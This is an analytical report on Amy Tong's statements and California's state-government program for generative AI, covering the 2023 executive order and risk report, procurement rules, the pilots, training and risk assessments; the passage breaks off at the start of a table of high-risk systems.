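# Amy Tong's public statements on managing AI risk in California state government

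## 2023: Tong's office, the executive order and the first risk report

Amy Tong ran the California Government Operations Agency (GovOps) from 2022 to 2025 and led the state's early work on generative AI (GenAI), which produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made the technology familiar, and by mid-2023 state governments had to decide whether their employees could use it, for which tasks and under what checks. Tong has spoken publicly about those decisions ever since, first as a cabinet secretary, then as an adviser to Governor Gavin Newsom, and since June 2026 as head of the AI practice at the lobbying firm Ballard Partners. In her state posts she dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI, while the governor and the legislature were responsible for rules for the companies that build it.

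### From data centers to the cabinet

Tong came to the United States with her family in 1986, and they relied on public services while they settled in California, according to her biography at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). She earned degrees in management information systems and business administration at California State University, Sacramento. Nearly all her posts from 2008 on were technical, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces appointments 7.8.2026* (2026). She ran the data center of the public employees' pension fund until 2011, then served as chief technology officer in the tax administration, chief information officer of the State Lottery and, from 2014 to 2016, chief information officer of the Health and Human Services Agency.

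In 2016 Governor Jerry Brown made Amy Tong the state's chief information officer and head of the Department of Technology, a post she held until 2021. Newsom then moved her to the small Office of Digital Innovation and, two months later, on February 7, 2022, announced her appointment as Secretary of GovOps (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom Appoints Government Operations Agency and State Transportation Agency Secretaries*, 2022). She held that cabinet post for three years. On February 28, 2025, Newsom named the tax director Nick Maduros to succeed her and kept Tong on as a senior counselor. Her last day with the state was January 31, 2026 (StateScoop, *Amy Tong, California’s longtime public servant, leaves state government*).

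GovOps houses the departments that other departments depend on. Near the end of Tong's time there, the California Government Operations Agency (2025) counted 13 departments, boards and programs under its direct responsibility. The most relevant here are the Department of Technology, which oversees the quality of computer projects, the Department of General Services, which handles purchasing, and the Department of Human Resources, which deals with job classifications and training. A state that wants its workers to use GenAI needs somewhere to test the tools, contracts with vendors and training for staff, and Tong was responsible for all three. She was well suited to the job, having also run the Department of Technology for five years. On its page *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*, the agency describes itself as leading the GenAI work across the administration.

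### What the governor ordered

Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on September 6, 2023. He and the legislature had so far been wary of regulating AI, partly for fear of hindering businesses that fuel the state's economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants to shape AI’s future. Can California lead the way?* (2023). The order avoided that question by dealing with the state's own offices. Its main duties, from the text on the State of California's *Executive order* page, were these:

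| Duty | Responsible bodies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the best uses of GenAI in state government and on its risks | GovOps, Department of Technology, Office of Data and Innovation, Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development | 60 days (November 5, 2023) |
| Inventory of current high-risk uses | All agencies under the governor, reporting to the Department of Technology | 60 days |
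| Guidelines for purchasing, use and training | GovOps, General Services, Department of Technology, Cybersecurity Integration Center | January 2024 |
| Classified analysis of GenAI threats to energy infrastructure | Cybersecurity Integration Center, State Threat Assessment Center | March 2024 |
| Sandboxes, meaning computing environments cut off from the state's working systems | Department of Technology | March 2024 |
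| Guidelines on the effects of GenAI on vulnerable communities | GovOps, Department of Technology, Office of Data and Innovation | July 2024 |
| Consideration of pilots, meaning time-limited trials of a tool on one state task | All agencies under the governor | July 2024 |
| Training for state workers | GovOps, Department of Technology, Human Resources, Labor and Workforce Development Agency | July 2024 |
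| New terms for project approval, purchasing and contracts | GovOps, General Services, Department of Technology | January 2025 |
| Criteria for judging the effects of GenAI on the state workforce | GovOps, Human Resources, Labor and Workforce Development Agency | January 2025 |

GovOps shares responsibility for six of the ten. It has no part in the energy analysis, which Newsom gave to two centers inside his emergency services office. That analysis was to cover "mass casualty events" and ways to keep AI systems "under effective human control". Others therefore got most of the work on the order's gravest dangers, and Tong's share was closer to ordinary administration, covering purchasing, testing and training. The order placed no duties on AI companies.

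### "The middle ground"

That autumn Tong explained the approach in an interview with StateScoop, a news outlet that covers technology in state government. The interview most likely took place in October 2023. *California publishes first report on generative AI risks, potential use cases* (2023), which StateScoop published on November 21, places the outlet's conversation with her colleague Liana Bailey-Crimmins, then the state's chief information officer, in the previous month.

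Tong called the state's course "the middle ground". Newsom had already voiced a similar idea when he announced the order in September, describing the state as "neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*, 2023). A cabinet secretary would be expected to keep to the governor's line, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of an independent opinion.

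Tong wanted pilots to show both the impact of a tool and ways to reduce its risks. Newsom's order required pilots to measure how GenAI could improve residents' access to services and support state employees, along with any effects particular to the agency's field. The two measures the order named are both benefits, so Tong was asking for something extra when she wanted pilots to address risks. She also held that residents will trust the state's use of GenAI only if the state is open about it.

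### The report of November 2023

The first product of the order was the California Government Operations Agency's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), which the governor's office released on November 21. That was 16 days after the deadline, but the order had required only that a draft reach the governor by then, and he may have received one on time. Tong led the multi-agency team that delivered the report, according to KEYT's *Governor’s Office issues initial generative artificial intelligence report on Tuesday* (2023). The team called it a first step, and a 2024 law required the state to keep it up to date.

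The team sorted the possible uses into six groups:

- summarizing and classifying material such as meeting records and public comments
- tailoring services to groups that now miss out on them
- translating documents and converting them to formats such as braille and audio
- writing software and converting old code
- finding patterns in large data sets, such as network logs or drone images of public works
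- saving energy and fuel, for instance by planning better routes for state vehicles

The team meant these as illustrations and wanted pilots before any of them went into service. It sometimes wrote more confidently than its evidence justified. It wrote that conversion tools "can accurately translate legacy codebases", though no trial supported the claim, and its list of risks a few pages later includes tasks where accuracy is paramount.

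The team grouped the risks under seven headings from the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, and added an eighth for the workforce. Under each heading, it separated the risks specific to GenAI from those that older AI already posed. "Shared" risks, such as the theft of a model, are about as severe as before. "Amplified" risks, such as the deliberate corruption of training data, are familiar ones that GenAI makes worse because it is cheaper, faster, more widespread or more complex. "New" risks come from the ability to generate convincing content. Agencies can rely on existing controls for shared risks but have to devise something for new ones. The categories are not firmly separated, and bias appears in all three.

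One of the new risks is that GenAI can fabricate information and present it as fact. People tend to accept an answer that "sounds right", and the team feared that residents would believe such errors when they came from a government tool, and would then trust the government less. Asking a model to explain its answer is a poor remedy, because research has shown that its explanation can be inaccurate. This complicates Tong's link between transparency and trust, because a department can tell residents that it used GenAI and still have no reliable account of why the system gave a particular answer.

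On privacy, the team described models that leak personal details from their training data, such as medical records, and models that help someone re-identify people in anonymous data. It also saw a problem for the state in handling Californians' requests to remove their personal data, because removing it from a trained model may be impractical. Four interim rules, meant to apply until the purchasing guidelines were ready, addressed some of these problems. Employees could use only GenAI tools that the state provided, on approved equipment. They could never enter state or residents' data into free services such as ChatGPT. Departments should explain in plain language how a service uses GenAI and disclose the content it generates. Staff should check output for accuracy and paraphrase it instead of copying it.

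The team argued that bias is harder to correct in GenAI than in older systems because the training data is so much larger. It noted that language models often perform poorly for people who are not native English speakers, although better access for these same people is among the main benefits listed. The team proposed that experts use GenAI to help them translate, with a quality check before anything reached the public.

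The team wrote only briefly about weapons. In a table of new safety risks, it wrote that GenAI may help bad actors design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it added a sentence on dangerous biological materials. StateScoop singled out this item as one of the most alarming in the document. None of the safeguards the team proposed would do much to reduce the risk, because they govern tools that the state buys and runs, and a person seeking a weapon would use some other system.

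To identify high-risk uses, the team used a definition in state law that was due to take effect on January 1, 2024. It covers automated systems that "assist or replace" human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Because of the word "assist", a tool that only drafts a recommendation for a caseworker can count. A chatbot that wrongly tells a resident she does not qualify for a benefit arguably does not, because it isn't used to make the decision, although the team worried about that kind of error.

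Oversight would then increase with the risk. For low-risk tools, departments would track things like staff uptake, time saved and the quality of the output. For moderate-risk tools, they would also compare the work with and without the tool. High-risk tools would need testing before release, including deliberate attempts to make them fail, followed by monitoring, feedback from affected communities, a way to appeal decisions, and an evaluation of whether the tool was necessary. The team gave no rule for telling low risk from moderate. It was firmer about public benefits, calling a human reviewer "critical" for any output that leads to an eligibility decision. Roxana Daneshjou, an AI researcher at Stanford's medical school, took a similar view in KTVU's *California report highlights benefits and risks of generative AI use*. She said the state should test before assuming any improvement, and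 that the models were not ready for "any kind of standalone decision-making".

### How much of this was Tong's own view

In a short statement on the report's release, Tong said, "California can pioneer thoughtful and innovative approaches to GenAI adoption in state government." She promised "careful use and well-designed trials" through which the state would learn how to deploy the technology, ease its employees' work and improve services. She named no risks, although the report was mostly about them.

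Tong's cheerful quotation is weak evidence of her views, because press offices usually draft such lines and clear them with several people. It also appeared beside an equally cheerful one from Bailey-Crimmins. The StateScoop interview is better evidence because Tong was answering a reporter's questions, though the reporter chose which answers to print and a full transcript would be better still. The agency report is the weakest guide to her opinions, although she led the team. Several agencies worked on it, and Newsom had settled many of its topics in advance, including bad actors, public health and democratic processes. Its passage on weapons shows what the state's team thought worth listing, but is poor evidence of how much Tong herself worried about them.

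### What the middle ground excluded

On June 21, 2023, Maine prohibited GenAI in all state business for at least six months, saying that the full risk was unknown (State of Maine, 2023). Tong's position ruled out both a ban like Maine's and letting employees use whatever they liked. On the second point, Government Technology reported that she told a state commission in May 2024, "We're trying to not follow the rush".

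In the short run, California's approach was closer to Maine's than it looks. Under the interim rules, California state employees whose department provided no GenAI tool could not use one for work, and the sandboxes were not due until March 2024. The main difference was that California had largely settled on adopting GenAI. Newsom had told every agency under him to consider pilots and purchases, and Tong spoke of learning "how to deploy" it. The state could still turn down any particular tool, and the team wanted each one compared with existing ways of working.

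The phrase settles little between those two extremes. Neither the order nor the report defined a result that would end a pilot or an error rate too high for a public service. No field of government was off limits. Even for critical applications and tasks that need empathy, the team objected to GenAI "without human operators and significant oversight", which leaves room for using it with them. How closely operators would have to check, and how much time they would have for each case, was left to the guidelines and pilots of 2024.

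Tong's middle ground, like everything else she said in 2023, was compatible with almost any position on regulating AI companies, from strict duties for developers to none at all. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California examines benefits, risks of using artificial intelligence in state government*, bills on problems such as AI bias had made little headway in the 2023 session, and lawmakers were preparing new ones for January.

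## 2024: testimony, purchasing rules and pilots

Tong began 2024 with a list of risks and a set of deadlines, and on February 21 she told state senators how she meant to handle both. She spoke at a joint hearing on AI in state government, called by the Governmental Organization Committee and a budget subcommittee. CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), is better evidence of her views than a press release because it has her whole statement. However, she had prepared the statement, and no senator questioned her on it.

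### "Learn by doing"

"Our goal is to learn by doing," Tong said. Departments would start with pilots, involve their employees from the time they drafted a purchase, and ask community organizations to help judge the tools. They would do this before the state decided whether a pilot should become a real service. Her agency would also write its policies in versions and revise them as it learned from the pilots. She said the state had already consulted more than 70 outside entities and 140 individuals, including academics, local and federal officials, community groups and labor leaders, but she gave no example of anything the state had changed in response.

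Michael Karanicolas, who runs a technology law institute at UCLA, had warned the senators that morning about officials who spend so much on a tool that they cannot let it fail. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative asked for clear benchmarks for ending contracts. Tong said the evaluations would determine whether a pilot continued, but she did not name any benchmarks.

Liana Bailey-Crimmins, the state's chief information officer, spoke next and described the technical safeguards. The pilots would use only data that was already public, with no personal or confidential information. They would run in a sandbox behind its own firewall, which security staff would monitor around the clock. She also promised encryption, access limits, and cloud services that met FedRAMP, the federal security standard. The state would keep ownership of its data. These measures protect the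 state's systems and residents' privacy during a trial. They offer much less protection against false answers, which cause harm once a tool has left the sandbox and someone relies on it.

### Consultation or bargaining

The sharpest disagreement at the hearing was over how much say state workers should have in new technology. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center wanted its purchase and use to be a mandatory subject of bargaining, which would require the state to negotiate with unions about it. She wanted unions involved when a department first defines a problem, before any purchasing begins. Sandra Barreiro of the union SEIU California made the same demand during public comment. She said department heads are far removed from the work and usually consult employees after the fact. She added that retraining costs money, may call for higher salaries, and raises the question of whether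 there are enough better jobs.

Senator Steve Padilla asked the state's panel whether it had a protocol for involving employees. The transcript attributes the reply to a senator, but Padilla thanked "Director" for it, so the speaker was apparently Bailey-Crimmins. She said workers define the problem, set the requirements, help evaluate vendors' proposals and check the tool's output.

That answers the complaint about timing, if departments really work that way, but not the demand for bargaining. A department that consults its workers can listen and then do as it planned, whereas one with a duty to bargain has to negotiate first. Nobody on the state's panel addressed this difference.

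### The purchasing guidelines of March 2024

On March 21 the state published GovOps' *State of California GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* (2024), which Newsom had ordered for January. Four departments wrote them as interim guidance, with a final policy to follow in 2025.

The guidelines distinguish intentional purchases, in which a department sets out to buy a GenAI product, from incidental ones, in which GenAI comes as part of something else, such as an office program with a new writing assistant. Every department has to prepare for incidental purchases by putting an executive in charge of monitoring GenAI, sending leaders and purchasing staff to training, and reviewing its rules on acceptable use. For an intentional purchase, a department must also identify the need first, talk to the employees who would use the tool, assess the tool's risks, test it before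 putting it into service, and set up a team to keep evaluating it.

Several of the contract rules are strict:

- Every solicitation, whatever its value, must require bidders to disclose any GenAI.
- A department's chief information officer must evaluate the risk and consult the Department of Technology before a GenAI purchase.
- A contract amendment that adds GenAI or changes the level of risk goes back to the Department of Technology for review.
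- If a GenAI function turns up in an existing contract without the department's consent, the department must consult the Department of Technology about that too.

The last rule addresses the GenAI that software companies were adding to products the state already used. The disclosure rule came first, with full compliance due by April 30, according to the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024).

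Jeffery Marino, director of the Office of Data and Innovation, described the guidelines as "tools, not rules" in StateScoop's *‘Tools, not rules’* (2024). That description understates how binding they are, since they often use the word "must". He also said that departments were responsible for any unintended consequences. Tong's agency therefore set the terms of a purchase, while each department decided whether to buy and took the blame for a bad decision.

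Tong's statement on release day, in GovOps' *California releases GenAI guidelines* (2024), consists of two sentences about "ethical, transparent and trustworthy" use and better services for Californians. It adds almost nothing, since both sentences appear nearly word for word in the summary at the front of the guidelines.

A reporter questioned Tong at a San Jose conference held by Nvidia, a chipmaker that was also one of the state's outside advisers on GenAI. CalMatters (2024) pointed out that the rules covered only generative AI, although older kinds of AI had already hurt Californians. The state's unemployment agency had denied more than 600,000 claims after it began using a fraud-detection algorithm, according to a 2022 report by the Legislative Analyst's Office. Tong replied that the guidelines were not weak just because they would not have prevented those errors. Jonathan Porat, the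 state's chief technology officer, compared the effort to a book in which the contract rules were the table of contents and later guidelines would be the chapters.

Neither reply answers the objection. The later chapters that Porat listed, on marginalized communities, workforce effects and training, came from the same order and were also about GenAI. Under the guidelines' definition, machine learning and decision-support tools "are not GenAI on their own". Detecting fraud in tax filings is listed among the common uses of GenAI, so a generative fraud detector would need a risk assessment under these rules and an older type would not, even if both made the same mistake about the same person. Tong could fairly have said that Newsom's order limited her to GenAI. Albert Gehami, San Jose's privacy officer, who had advised the state on the rules, called them a net positive and a good foundation,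 but noted that some of the most harmful AI is arguably not generative.

### Five pilots

By then the pilots were under way. The state had published its first problem statements in January, and GovOps' *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024) announced the vendors on May 9.

| Pilot | Department | Task for the tool | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic mobility insights | Transportation | Analyze traffic patterns and find bottlenecks | Accenture, Deloitte |
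| Vulnerable roadway users | Transportation | Study near misses to find dangerous places | Deloitte, INRIX |
| Call center productivity | Tax and Fee Administration | Find answers to business tax questions for call center staff | Ignyte, SymSoft |
| Language access | Health and Human Services Agency | Make information on benefits available to people with limited English | Accenture, later also Smartling |
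| Health care facility inspections | Public Health | Turn inspectors' findings into citations that match the rules | Accenture, Ignyte |

With Smartling, the state had ten contracts with six companies. It paid $1 for each and allowed six months for testing.

The call center pilot shows how the process worked from start to finish. The Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA) runs more than 40 tax and fee programs. Its call center answered over 660,000 calls in 2022–23, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project*. CalMatters reported that in the busy season calls rise to as many as 10,000 a day and the average wait goes from four minutes to 20. Agents look up the tax code by hand while listening to the caller. In January 2024 the department published this as a problem and asked for a tool that could search its reference material and suggest answers for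 staff to give by telephone and live chat. At that stage, Tong said the state could use GenAI safely "with the proper guardrails and engagement in place," according to MeriTalk's *California Wants to Improve Call Centers With AI*.

The state then ran the purchase as a Request for Innovative Ideas, or RFI2. Angela Shell, the state's chief procurement officer, told the Senate that an RFI2 begins with the problem and leaves the solution to the vendors. In an ordinary purchase, the state sets the requirements and bidders offer to meet them. In an RFI2, vendors can ask the state questions at a conference, and everyone sees the answers. Vendors submit concept papers, a team of specialists evaluates them, and the state signs pilot contracts with one or more vendors. If a pilot succeeds, the state can negotiate a full contract without starting again.

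CDTFA chose two competitors, Ignyte and SymSoft, and both built tools in the sandbox. The department tested whether GenAI could give accurate answers faster than an agent could find them. Nick Maduros, who ran the department and later succeeded Tong at GovOps, said in May that the tool would listen to a call and bring up the relevant tax code, and the agent would decide whether to use it. "If it turns out it doesn't serve the public better, then we're out $1," he said, as Nguyễn reported in *California to tap generative AI tools to increase services access, reduce traffic jams* (2024). A year later, the department picked SymSoft, as it announced in *California Moving Forward with Generative Artificial Intelligence in State Call Center* (2025).

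This is a sensible way to buy something that nobody understands well yet. The state sees a working tool before it commits, and it can compare two vendors' work on the same problem. The low price also helps with the danger that Karanicolas described, because no official has to defend a large sum already spent. But the one-dollar price does not include state employees' time, and vendors accept it in the hope of a much larger contract.

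The risk rating deserves more doubt. A spokesperson for the administration told Nguyễn that all the tools were low risk because they did not touch confidential or personal data. This reasoning leaves out the harm a wrong answer can do. New York City had recently given small businesses a chatbot that advised them to break the law, and it needed no confidential data to do so. California's design was safer because an employee stood between the tool and the taxpayer, but that protection depended heavily on the employee.

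### What a human in the loop does

Tong's main assurance was that employees would stay involved when AI was used. In the May 9 announcement, she said the state would learn about the technology and come to trust it by testing it with "a human in the loop at every step". The phrase usually means that a person checks a system's output before anyone acts on it. Under the looser March guidelines, GenAI would require a human in the loop "in many instances", and that person's job was to give the model feedback. Bernhardt had used a similar phrase, "worker in the loop", for the more ambitious idea of giving employees a part in deciding which technology the state adopts.

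By August 2025, the phrase had a fairly specific meaning at the call center. Officials told Tax Notes for *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (2025) that an employee would review each answer before reading it to a taxpayer, and that taxpayers would get nothing from the tool in writing. The tool would cite the statute or publication it had drawn on. Employees could ignore it and ask a colleague or search by hand instead.

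These are real protections, and the citation may be the most useful because it gives the agent something to check. But the department wanted the tool to shorten calls and waits, and checking takes time, so an agent with callers waiting will be tempted to trust a plausible answer. Staff also need the authority to reject an answer. Christopher Nielsen of the California Nurses Association told the Senate hearing about a poll in which 24 percent of nurses said that algorithms regularly prompted them to act against their patients' interests, and only 17 percent said that they could override such systems. The association is campaigning on the issue and hospitals are not call centers, so the figures prove little about tax calls, but they do show that a person can work with an algorithm without having the power to overrule it. CDTFA's agents, by contrast, were free to ignore the tool.

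### Before the Little Hoover Commission

On May 23 Tong testified to the Little Hoover Commission, an independent body that advises the governor and the legislature on how the state is run. She said California wanted "responsible adoption" and was not rushing to use "the latest and greatest because it's a fun thing to do", according to Government Technology's *California Working on ‘Responsible Adoption’ of Generative AI*. But two weeks earlier, when Nguyễn asked when a successful tool might go into service, Tong had said that "GenAI doesn't wait for you" and that the state was moving as fast as it could.

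The two remarks can fit together, since a state might test quickly and still be choosy about what it buys. Each also suits its audience, one a reporter at the launch of the pilots and the other a panel of overseers. The schedule partly supports both. Six months is short for a government technology trial, and on September 26, before the six months were up, GovOps brought more than 30 technology companies to Sacramento to discuss a second set of problems, including housing plans and recession forecasts. But a full year passed between the first pilot contracts and the tax department's decision to buy.

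Several commissioners worried about failed projects and risks to critical infrastructure. At the February hearing, Senator Tom Umberg recalled one failed project, the state's attempt to replace its payroll system. It began in the early 2000s, ended in years of litigation and an $83 million settlement with the software company SAP, and still had not produced a working replacement. Tong acknowledged the risks and pointed to the close monitoring of the pilots inside the sandbox. That is a good answer about the trials, but projects like the payroll system fail later, when a department tries to connect new software to old systems and thousands of users. A sandbox cut off from those systems can't test for that. RFI2 is the stronger part of her case because it lets the state abandon a project before the expensive stage.

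Tong also told the commissioners that GenAI should supplement the state's roughly 250,000 workers, not replace them, and gave call centers as an example. She repeated the point in September, saying in GovOps (2025) that the goal was "to enhance our services, not replace our workforce". Her position was consistent all year, but it is a statement of intent and covers only one of labor's concerns. Bernhardt had also spoken of heavier workloads, the loss of skills, and employees taking the blame when new technology doesn't work, all of which can happen without layoffs. At the May hearing, Irene Green of SEIU Local 1000, a state employees' union, again asked for collective bargaining, according to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary, *Little Hoover Commission hears state officials, industry and labor* (2024). The same summary records Tong's promise of training and "upskilling", which partly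 addresses the concern about skills but not the request for bargaining.

### Equity, in words and in guidelines

Tong spoke about equity in general terms. In February she promised to keep "the communities we serve" at the forefront and to involve community organizations in evaluating the pilots. In March she spoke of services for all Californians. Mark Ghaly, the health and human services secretary, made the most specific commitment that year, saying in the May announcement that historically marginalized communities should be "not only included but first to benefit".

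The state's guidelines for evaluating GenAI's impacts started from possible harm. Newsom had ordered them for July 2024, and in September he signed a bill that made producing them a legal duty, according to DataGuidance's *California* (2024). They came out on December 20, more than five months late. In *California releases Guidelines for Evaluating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024), GovOps told departments that it was "crucial to consider the potential impacts on vulnerable and marginalized communities" when weighing uses of GenAI. Tong had mostly presented communities as partners and beneficiaries, but the guidelines made each department responsible for finding out whether a tool might fail some of them.

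The delay mattered more than the difference in language. The six months allowed for the first pilots had run out by December, so departments planned and tested them without this guidance. One pilot was for people with limited English, a group that language models often serve badly, according to the 2023 risk report. Departments did have the March guidelines, under which they were to ask whether a tool was accessible and culturally appropriate and whether the problem itself was framed unfairly. The new guidelines came out before the state decided what to buy in the spring of 2025. But Tong had said that the state would learn from its pilots, and it ran the first ones before it had finished deciding what to look for on equity.

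### The Commission's verdict

The Little Hoover Commission published *Artificial Intelligence and California State Government* in December 2024. Eyragon's *Little Hoover to Circle Back on AI in Government Report* lists the report's nine recommendations, several of which bear directly on Tong's program. The Commission thought California was too cautious about giving state workers general-purpose GenAI tools and removing barriers that kept departments from adopting the technology. The state's approach in 2023 and 2024 had mainly given employees GenAI tools for particular tasks. The Commission also asked for mandatory AI training, Government Technology reported. GovOps had opened free courses to state employees in July, but most employees didn't have to enroll.

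The Commission wanted more control in other areas. It recommended that the state extend its GenAI purchasing and risk rules to all technologies with "significant risk", a gap that CalMatters had raised with Tong in March. An older fraud-detection algorithm would then be subject to the same rules as a chatbot. The Commission called for worker input "through various channels", which was less than the unions had demanded. It also proposed a state AI council, a public computing center and a select committee of the legislature to oversee the government's use of AI.

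The Commission set a public hearing for August 27, 2026, to review what the state had done about the nine recommendations. By then Tong had left state government.

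## 2025 to January 2026: from pilots to everyday use

When Tong became senior counselor to the governor in early 2025, she stopped running the state's GenAI program day to day and no longer led a large staff or dealt regularly with vendors. She now worked on government efficiency, as well as technology and recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires. She described the job soon afterwards in Industry Insider — California's *Tong on New Senior Counselor Role*. When the reporter asked whether she was forming a California version of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, Tong said she avoided the name and that Newsom had championed efficiency since he took office. With a very tight budget ahead, she wanted departments to keep their services and find different ways to deliver them, "not just faster doing the same thing".

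### Faster purchasing, earlier disclosure

Tong agreed with vendors that the state still took too long to buy technology, and she promised to press for a shorter, simpler process. As one remedy, she wanted the state to talk to companies sooner by holding more days on which vendors demonstrate their products in response to a published problem. The state would treat these events as market research, because she found the formal purchasing process too restrictive for an open conversation.

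The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025), in force from February 20, requires all solicitations and contracts for information technology and telecommunications to provide for disclosure of GenAI. Vendors must disclose GenAI when it is part of what the state is buying or when it materially affects the contract's risk, functions or performance. On paper, this is narrower than the 2024 guidelines, which required bidders to disclose any GenAI. The department also retired a separate reporting form.

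Some people still thought the rules would require time and effort from vendors. Tong said she did not want to speak for the Department of Technology, but she defended its approach. She said early disclosure would "save a lot of scrutiny down the road" and that the legislature was right to care about privacy. She added that the state would adjust the process if it became too laborious.

Tong's argument holds for delays that occur when a department discovers GenAI late in a purchase and has to stop to assess it. Early disclosure avoids those delays. Other checks, such as testing a tool with the employees who will use it, lengthen a purchase whenever they happen. They are still needed because the state learns from a disclosure only that GenAI is present, not whether it works, so her argument doesn't resolve the conflict between speed and caution in testing.

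Vendors also make this disclosure to a state purchasing office, not to residents, so it does little to provide the openness about the government's use of GenAI that Tong tied to public trust in 2023.

### Expectations and training

In April 2025 Tong gave a keynote speech to the California State Association of Counties (CSAC). *Back to the Future* (CSAC, 2025) summarizes the speech in the words of the association's staff. She argued that governments should use GenAI to augment their workforce and make everybody's job more effective, and that leaders and employees at every level needed to hear this clearly. She said managers should first set expectations, then bring in hands-on training and listen to employees' ideas for using AI. She invited local governments to contact the Department of Technology about testing tools in the state's sandbox, a secure environment that a small county would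 struggle to build itself, and about using some of the department's training materials.

GovOps and three other bodies took the same position on jobs in the State of California's *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (July 2025), writing that GenAI would improve services "rather than supplant human workers". Newsom had ordered criteria, due by January, for judging GenAI's effects on the workforce. The agencies took theirs from a federal personnel framework with four headings: strategic planning, talent management, performance culture and evaluation. Under each, managers ask how much a GenAI tool has affected the organization.

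These criteria are too loose to test Tong's promise. The agencies set no measure of jobs lost, heavier workloads or declining skills, which were among the unions' concerns in 2024, so a department could complete the review without learning whether a tool had made its employees' work worse. In the report, the agencies did draw one concrete lesson from the pilots, which is that each GenAI use needs a permanent team, with one person running the program and another studying the needs of its users.

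Training became more formal, at least in policy. The 2024 courses were optional, according to Industry Insider — California's *CalHR to Offer State Workers Training in Generative AI*, but the February 2025 rules require employees to complete the GenAI training relevant to their roles. By December the state had more than 20 courses, including boot camps and a five-course certificate, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025). The general course is less hands-on than Tong's speech suggested. It takes about two and a half hours online, and employees need a supervisor's approval to enroll, according to the State of California. In June 2026 the California Department of Technology's *Comprehensive GenAI Training Guide* (2026) set out a basic tier for all state employees.

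Neither the agencies in July 2025 nor the governor's office in December said how many employees had finished a course. The number of courses is a poor substitute because it doesn't show what anyone learned. Pennsylvania has a stricter rule for its staff, who cannot log in to the state's ChatGPT service until they have completed training (Sofi, 2026, *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*).

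### What the pilots produced

Three of the five pilots led to contracts, which Newsom announced on April 29, 2025. The Department of Transportation (Caltrans) bought both tools it had piloted. Accenture's traffic tool runs on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, and Deloitte's road safety tool runs on Google's Gemini. The tax department bought SymSoft's call center assistant, which runs on Anthropic's Claude and searches more than 16,000 pages of reference material.

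Newsom announced no contract that day for the other two pilots, which covered translation of benefits information and citations for health facility inspections. In June 2026, the State of California's *Language access project* page still described the translation tool as being tested. That is weak evidence of the tool's status, because the state's *California is the home of GenAI* page also described the call center tool as being tested, more than a year after the state bought it.

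The published results give little detail. The governor's office reported in *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025) that SymSoft's tool had reduced the average time needed to handle an inquiry, but did not say by how much. It added that the tax department normally moves 280 employees to the call center at peak times and would now need to move fewer. It gave no comparison with Ignyte's competing tool and no error rate, although accuracy was one of the two things the pilot was meant to test. For Caltrans, it reported that the tools had found patterns and recommended improvements, but gave no figures on whether the recommendations were sound. The California Government Operations Agency published its pilot contracts with the six vendors, but those predate the tests.

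Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told a conference that the traffic pilot had raised a question of fairness: "Who is the model optimizing traffic for?" His team had added data to answer it, according to StateTech's *NASCIO 2025 Midyear* (2025). He also said that employees who had maintained technology from the 1970s and 1980s were now managing GenAI projects.

The state probably learned from its pilots, as Tong had said it would, since it chose between competing vendors and did not buy everything it tested. But she had also told senators that evaluations would determine which pilots continued, and without those evaluations outsiders cannot judge whether the state chose well. Another state or a county considering a similar tool can learn little from "reduced" handling times.

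### The risk assessment form

Departments record the risks of a GenAI tool on a form that the state introduced in January 2024. According to the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), they must complete the form for every GenAI purchase, renewal and in-house system. They must also complete it for free services if employees enter state data, and for tools they acquired before the form existed.

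The department's chief information officer rates the tool separately on the harm a security failure could do, the type of data and the use. The highest of the three ratings becomes the overall level.

- High risk covers tools that process personal or confidential data, and those that support decisions on public safety.
- Moderate risk covers public-facing chatbots, customer service and recommendations on legal or tax matters, as well as output that no qualified person has checked.
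- Low risk covers tools such as grammar checkers, translation and summaries, if they use no personal or confidential data.

Every completed form goes to the Department of Technology, and projects rated moderate or high risk must also complete a second part. In 2024, a spokesperson rated all five pilots low risk based only on their data. Under the 2025 table, the call center assistant would seem to be moderate risk, since it helps staff answer tax questions. The 2025 system is better because it takes some account of the harm a wrong answer can do. It is less convincing on translation, where a mistake about eligibility could cause a family to lose its benefits.

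The department has revised the form three times, most recently in August 2025, when it added a section on engaging with labor relations. This fits Tong's 2024 promise to write policies in versions, and with the last change the department at least acknowledged the unions' complaint.

The public may never see a completed form. The instructions call it confidential and say it "may be exempt from disclosure", while the footer reads "Confidential and Exempt". The department relies on a part of the public records law that protects computer security information. It is doubtful that this covers a whole form, because departments also use the form to describe what a tool is for and how staff will check its output. The department could publish those parts without helping an attacker.

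### The inventory of high-risk systems

AB 302, a 2023 law, gave the public another way to learn about high-risk automated systems by requiring the Department of Technology to report on them every year. It uses the legal definition that the 2023 risk report had adopted. Unlike the risk form, the law covers older kinds of AI as well as GenAI.

For the first inventory, 198 of 204 agencies answered a survey in the summer of 2024, while Tong still ran GovOps. None reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). That was plainly wrong, because the corrections department had scored prisoners with software called COMPAS for at least a decade, as KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) pointed out.

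In June 2026, after Tong had left, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use:

| System | Agency | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
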